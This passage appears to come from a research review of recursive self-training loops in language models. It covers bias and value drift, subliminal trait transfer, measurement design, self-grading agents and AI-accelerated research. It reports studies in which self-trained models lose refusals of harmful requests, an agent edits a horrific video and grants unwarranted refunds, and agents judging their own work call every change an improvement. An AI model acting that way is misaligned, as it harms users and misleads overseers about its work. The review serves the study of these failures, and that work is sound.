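Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. That holds for the first round, when the gap rose while MMLU scores barely changed. By round three, MMLU scores had clearly fallen in both versions. Perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so this may only mean that the text became more predictable.

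With whole texts, the gap peaked in round two and then returned almost to its starting level. It probably narrowed because the model had become less accurate, not fairer. Its accuracy in recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, and a model that only guesses treats men and women alike. On SOFA, a separate test of social bias, its score was still above the starting level (0.71 compared with 0.51). With completions, the SOFA score doubled to 1.02.

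Bias doesn't have to grow in every loop. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed three recursive generations of instructions written with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and its results suggest that gender bias moves towards a common level regardless of where it starts. Three generations are few for establishing an equilibrium, but iterated learning predicts this pattern.

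*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that when models trained recursively on tweets by US senators, extreme political leans on either side weakened, a moderate left-wing lean strengthened, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed.

Movement towards a single point could explain all of these changes. Suppose political lean runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and every chain moves 60% of the way towards −0.4. A chain that starts at −0.9 ends at −0.6, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.12, so both become less extreme. A chain that starts at −0.2 moves further left, to −0.32, and one that starts at 0.2 crosses the centre to −0.16. An experiment with only one starting lean would have found amplification, moderation or reversal, depending on the lean it used.

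### Values in prompts that models rewrite

Models also seem to settle on characteristic values when they change their instructions instead of their weights. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had six models rewrite their own prompts in nine runs each, then recorded which kinds of values each final prompt mentioned. It measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of values they shared divided by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.587 between runs of the same model and 0.476 between runs of different models. When the runs were randomly relabelled, the same-model average was 0.493, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, although different models still had many values in common.

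*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gave coding agents different initial statements of values and let some agents revise theirs in every iteration. The range of average final scores was three times as wide among agents with fixed values as among agents that could revise them. The scores measured programming performance, so they show that the agents' results became more alike, but not necessarily that their values did. The revised statements became longer and more specific to the task.

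### Refusals before and after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the models that Absolute Zero had trained on Python tasks the models wrote themselves. They gave each model harmful requests before and after self-training. In the table, the HarmBench and SALAD-Bench scores are the share of answers judged safe, and the RedCode-Gen score is the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

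| Qwen2.5 model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All four models also became less safe on a further test. The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. This is the clearest evidence that the models became less likely to refuse. Some of the decline on the other tests may come from the models becoming more capable, because an answer can also count as safe when the model fails to give useful help.

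Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, running HarmBench every ten steps to see when the loss happened. The share of safe answers declined gradually. The self-generated tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful content would not have prevented the decline. Additional safety training afterwards raised the general 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, slightly below its original 64%.

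The group found similar losses in a computer-use agent that trained on tasks chosen from its own failures. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The agent refused to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers before this training, but began editing the video after it.

Refusal rates can fall without any change to the weights. A coding agent based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of malicious requests, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

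The change can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent that remembered earlier cases behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to offer refunds that the company shouldn't have paid, a change that a 50-round test would have missed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers prompt a model to love an animal, such as the wolf, and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the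 prompt about wolves. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal, it may name the wolf much more often than before.

The shared starting point matters for self-training because every model in a retraining loop learns from a closely related model. A filter that checks what the text is about can't remove the trait, since nothing in the numbers refers to wolves. Nief's group cites evidence that the effect disappears if training skips the tokens that the two models would predict differently. But finding those tokens requires comparing the models, not just reading the text.

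Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. Most experiments of this kind on open models use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the addition's size. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After fine-tuning, the share was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the group trained all the weights, the effect vanished. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

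These results make subliminal learning a less likely cause of drift in loops that update all the weights. They don't fully support the paper's title, because Cloud's group also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The experiment also covers only one generation. If each model picked up half of its predecessor's unusual preference, an eighth would be left after three generations. A trait would last only if almost all of it carried over each generation or if something in the loop reinforced it.

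### Telling drift, selection and forgetting apart

Suppose a safety-trained model refuses 90% of harmful requests and its base model refuses 20%. After three rounds of self-training, the safety-trained model refuses 80%. The drop could be random drift, in which case another run might raise the refusal rate instead. It could also come from a judge that scores helpful-sounding answers higher and so favours compliance in every round. Or the model may be forgetting its safety training, which nothing in the loop refreshes, and returning to the base model's behaviour.

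Running three versions of the loop, each with several seeds, would distinguish these causes. The first is the ordinary loop. The second corrects the judge's scores so that refusals and other answers score equally on average, much as the length penalty described earlier corrected the scores of long answers. The third starts from the base model.

| Cause | Ordinary loop | Corrected judge | Start from the base model |
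|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Direction differs by seed | Direction still differs | Direction differs by seed |
| Biased judge | Same direction in every run | Shift disappears | Usually the same direction |
| Forgetting | Towards the base model in every run | Shift remains | Little or no shift |

Three seeds are too few to establish the direction of a shift. If each run were equally likely to go up or down, all three would agree 25% of the time, while eight would agree less than 1% of the time. A longer run also helps to separate the effect of a biased judge from forgetting. In the table below, forgetting closes 5% of the remaining distance to the base model per round, while the judge reduces the odds of a refusal by 24% per round through the compounding described earlier.

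| Rounds | Refusals, forgetting | Refusals, biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 62% | 37% |
| 50 | 25% | Almost 0% |

Existing results fit these categories only partly. No judge selected the text in the biography experiment, which rules out a biased judge. With completions, the bias rose above the level of both the starting model and the original base model, which had a gap of 10.3, so a simple return to the base model is also ruled out. Random drift is less likely because bias rose at first in both versions of the experiment. Amplification of the model's own bias, as among learners who maximise, would fit better.

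In the Absolute Zero experiments, at least the two general models started as base models, so a return to base-model behaviour can't explain their decline in safety. The reward didn't score refusals, but it did reward solving every task. Shao and colleagues suggest that self-training strengthens a model's focus on goals at the expense of safety. Training for equally long on human-written programming tasks could show whether the decline comes from self-training or from training on code in general.

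Another of their experiments looks more like selection by a biased judge. A program spent 20 iterations optimising how several copies of a model worked together on programming tasks. The resulting system generated three answers and combined them, tending to choose the most detailed one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, as the system chose a detailed piece of malware over a harmless outline.

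Few published experiments track values or safety for more than a handful of rounds. Proskurina's group ran five rounds, and the study of Gemma 2 had three. Shao's group ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps, each of which is also a round. That is unusually long for experiments that update the weights, but the runs cover only two models and one safety test. Chen and colleagues surveyed self-improvement research and described measurement good enough to guide governance as the field's most neglected area.

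## How long a run must be to show each effect

Three or four rounds are enough to show some of the effects described so far but far too few to show others. The table compares roughly how long each effect takes to appear with how long the studies usually run.

| Effect | What sets its pace | When it first shows | Usual length of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance loss | Number of samples per generation, $n$ | After about $n/2$ generations in a single chain | 3 to 10 generations for language models |
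| Accumulation bound | The shrinking weight of the newest batch | Advantage over replacement by the third fit, levelling off between 10 and 100 | 4 to 10 generations for language models, 100 for statistical ones |
| Judge bias | Difference in scores divided by $\beta$ | After about 6 rounds for a 5% bias and a test on 1,000 answers | 2 to 5 rounds for self-graded answers |
| Closing gap | How soon the judge runs out of answers it can tell apart | 1 to 3 rounds | 2 to 5 rounds |
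| Vote collapse | Model, number of problems, size of updates | Mostly 50 to 1,500 steps | A few hundred to 1,600 steps |
| Value drift | Strength of the pull in each round | Round 1 for gender bias, after generation 3 for the reversal in grammar | 3 to 10 rounds, or 200 steps |

Typical studies ran long enough to show the gap closing, but many stopped during the plateau, too early to show a late decline like the one in CREAM's ordinary loop.

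Showing that the error is bounded takes a much longer run than showing that two methods differ. In the regression, three fits are enough to distinguish replacement from accumulation. It is harder to tell a curve that levels off from one that keeps rising slowly. The error has a limit under subsampling but not with growing synthetic batches, yet after ten fits it is only about 10% lower under subsampling. After 100 fits it is 44% lower.

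Variance loss takes many generations to show in a single chain because chains also differ by chance. In the Gaussian loop with $n$ samples per generation, the logarithm of the variance typically falls by $2t/n$ in $t$ generations, while random differences between chains grow to about $\sqrt{2t/n}$. The two are equal at $t=n/2$, and the loss is twice the random variation at $t=2n$. For $n=100$, these are 50 and 200 generations.

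### A falling refusal rate

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and self-training lowers the true rate by half a percentage point per round. A test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/1000}$, or 0.95 points. The difference between the first test and a later one has a standard error of about 1.4 points. After three rounds the expected drop is 1.5 points, which a significance test at the 5% level would detect only about one time in five. After 20 rounds the expected drop is ten points, more than six times its standard error.

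Runs with different seeds also drift apart. Suppose each round moves the refusal rate up or down at random, typically by one point, on top of the steady decline. The net effect of these random shifts is typically about 1.7 points after three rounds and 4.5 after 20.

| Rounds | Expected drop | Error from the tests alone | Error with random shifts, one run | Error with random shifts, average of five runs |
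|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

Using more prompts reduces the error from the tests but not the random shifts. About 6,700 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop after three rounds if there were no such shifts, but with them, no number of prompts would be enough in a single run. Researchers would need about 17 runs of three rounds or two runs of 20 rounds, assuming they already know how much runs differ. These options require similar amounts of training, 51 and 40 rounds in total, but only the longer runs could show whether the decline continues.

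Testing after every round also helps. If the tests are the only source of error, a straight line fitted to four measurements gives the slope with a standard error of about 0.45 points per round. With 21 measurements, the standard error is about 0.04.

### Larger steps and smaller samples

Long runs are expensive, so researchers may want to use smaller samples in place of some of the rounds. This works well if sampling is the only source of error. An item with 100 copies in the original data has about a 52% chance of disappearing within 300 generations. In a loop a hundredth of the size, the same item has one copy and a 63% chance of disappearing within three generations. Rare items and overall variance both disappear about a hundred times faster in the smaller loop.

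Other effects don't speed up in this way. Low-temperature sampling narrows a Gaussian equally fast at any sample size. With majority voting, a smaller experiment can even be falsely reassuring, as the results of He's group with small problem sets show.

One way to test whether sampling error causes the loss of diversity is to run the loop with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples per generation and plot diversity against the number of generations divided by the sample size. If it does, the three curves should roughly coincide. If they coincide when plotted against the number of generations alone, something else determines how fast diversity falls.

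When the judge stays fixed, one round with a weaker penalty can in theory replace many, by the update rule given earlier. But that single round can only use answers that appear in the first model's samples. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. In a gradual loop, training on similar answers could make it common enough to appear later.

A single large step also leaves out changes in the judge, so it would not show the effect in the earlier example, where updating the judge each round sped up sharpening.

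Large updates can also cause failures of their own. He et al. used aggressive settings to reach the Model Collapse Step sooner, which helped them rank models. The resulting collapse times don't indicate how long the same models would last under ordinary settings.

### What to record during a run

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) call for independent tests across successive versions of a system. They point out that the scores a loop uses to accept changes can rise while correctness on outside measures falls.

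A frozen outside judge should score the same outputs as the loop's own judge. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether scores rose because the answers improved or because the loop's judge became more lenient, like the one in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* that drifted towards giving full marks.

A frozen judge has blind spots too, and a changing model may learn to exploit them, so researchers also need to measure true accuracy on a labelled sample. With 400 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline. If they use this sample for early stopping, they need a second one to report the result, because the highest checkpoint score is usually partly due to chance.

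Measuring diversity takes more than one metric. A count of unique word sequences, for example, would have missed the incoherent model in Liu and Han's experiments. Pass@k can reveal lost solutions, and checking for rare items from the original data can reveal lost content.

Researchers should also measure the distance from a frozen copy of the first model, because the reference model used in training often changes during the run.

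Some of the tests should cover behaviour that nobody is optimising, such as refusals, social bias and political lean. Their prompts and sampling settings have to stay the same throughout, or a change in the test could look like a change in the model.

Saved checkpoints let researchers test later for something they didn't think of at the start. A run of 512 rounds needs only ten checkpoints if researchers save them at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Since a collapse can happen within a few steps, it also makes sense to keep the most recent checkpoints until the next tests are complete.

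### Warning signs over 50 generations

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested a possible early warning sign in a retraining loop that ran for 50 generations. They repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m on its own continuations of 1,000 passages from software documentation, with no real passages in the training data. One version of the loop restarted from the original model each generation, and the other continued from the latest weights.

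Every generation answered the same set of test prompts. A frozen program turned each answer into a vector $v_i$ of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The warning sign comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the matrix

$$G=\sum_i v_i v_i^{\top},$$

which measure how far the answers extend in 384 independent directions. Gu's group calculated $\sum_j\log(\lambda_j+0.001)$, corrected it for the number of answers, and tracked its change since the start. The small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If every eigenvalue halved, the sum would fall by about 266.

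| Generation | Restarting from the original model | Continuing from the latest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −89 | −68 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 10 | −150 | −589 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Through generation five, the continuing loop looked no worse than the restarted one. Liu and Han also found little difference in a comparison of that length. By generation 20, the geometric mean of the eigenvalues had dropped by about 96% in the continuing loop, compared with 30% in the restarted loop. Restarting seems to matter a great deal over many generations, at least for this small model.

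The continuing loop declined unevenly, recovering from −656 to −266 between generations 11 and 16. A run that ended at generation 16 would have made the damage look temporary. Gu and colleagues report one run per setting, so it's unclear how much of this pattern would recur with another seed.

The measure is useful as a warning only with the right threshold. An alarm set at −100 would have gone off in generation four in both loops, although the restarted loop never fell below −181. An alarm set at −200 would have gone off only in the continuing loop, in generation seven. But −200 is easy to choose only after seeing both curves, and other models or prompts may need a different threshold.

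Simple measures of repetition gave a weaker or later signal. The share of distinct word pairs fell from about 0.7 to 0.33 in the restarted loop and 0.25 in the continuing one. The concentration of repeated phrases ended seven times higher in the continuing loop, but it rose more gradually than the spectral measure fell.

The kind of prompt also mattered. In the restarted loop, the spectral measure ended at −232 on creative prompts and −69 on neutral ones. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the prompt groups differ in size, but a test with only factual questions could miss much of the loss.

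The researchers also calculated a more cautious measure, based on an upper bound that allows for answers outside the sample. In the continuing loop it stayed near zero for 18 generations and then jumped by more than 1,900. They suggest that a few dominant directions had grown. But a few directions can add only a little to a sum of logarithms, so the jump may reflect a change in how many answers entered the calculation, and the measure would have been a poor warning sign on its own.

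### Agents that grade their own progress

A loop can mistake stagnation for progress even if nobody trains the model. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors, and the agent couldn't see how many signed up. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and one of three judges decided whether to keep it:

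- the agent itself
- a stronger model that read the files and the changes but had no access to the number of sign-ups
- a program that accepted a change only if sign-ups rose

Each version ran three times for six cycles, or 54 cycles in total. The agent called every change an improvement, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 30 of those cycles. With the agent as its own judge, average sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95 and ended at 77. With the stronger model as judge, they peaked at 100 and ended at 87. With the program as judge, they reached 113 and couldn't fall, because the rule excluded harmful changes.

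In one run where an agent judged its own changes, sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and 104 in the first three cycles, then fell to 98, 97 and 91. If the experiment had stopped after three cycles, the agent would have appeared to judge every change correctly. The early changes fixed obvious problems, such as unnecessary steps in the sign-up process. The later ones followed standard marketing advice, such as adding a customer's testimonial, and reduced sign-ups.

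The stronger model accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones. On another task, where it could check every requirement in the files, it made no such mistakes. Park and Choi conclude that access to the outcome matters more than the quality of the judge. Their simulation supports this for one task, but they chose how the simulated visitors would react, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real websites.

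The outside measure also had a flaw. Removing email verification improved the score because it raised the number of sign-ups, but the stronger model flagged that many of them would be unverified. An anchor keeps the loop from changing the measure, but the measure may still not capture what the developer wants.

Park and Choi began this work after seeing a similar problem in a real service. The service's agent loop ran for 61 cycles over six weeks and accepted its own work in all 57 cycles it evaluated. Visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. After the developers tied acceptance to outside results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes, although a single case can't establish the cause.

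### How closely closed loops resemble AI development

Real AI development takes in much more from outside the loop than most of these experiments do. Developers add new data, use outside tests, discard versions that fail and decide what to change next. Some of these inputs can change whether models get better or worse over time. In the earlier regression with half real and half synthetic data, for example, fresh real data made later models better than the first.

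Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most autonomous self-improvement loops saturate quickly, and that even the most sophisticated ones depend on outside benchmarks. This dependence is a limitation for a closed loop, but outside benchmarks are always available in ordinary development.

The best evidence on an open loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, where models help staff build later models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious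 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for saturation.

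Diminishing returns can persist even when progress speeds up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the higher pace. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that AI may now have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the overall rate of progress.

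How much of the acceleration comes from AI is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have increased the computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive, which puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour by people and AI, and $C$ is computing power for research. If $C$ stays the same, $L$ has to grow 3.5-fold to double the rate. If both grow together, doubling each is enough.

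On either account, the assessment is evidence against assuming that AI development as a whole will plateau as self-training runs do at round three or four. It doesn't show that self-training caused the gains, because AI can also speed up research by writing code and running experiments. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where outside checks work best. The faster pace has also lasted only about a year. That is long enough to show that this loop hasn't saturated yet, but too short to show how many more generations of models will keep improving at that rate.
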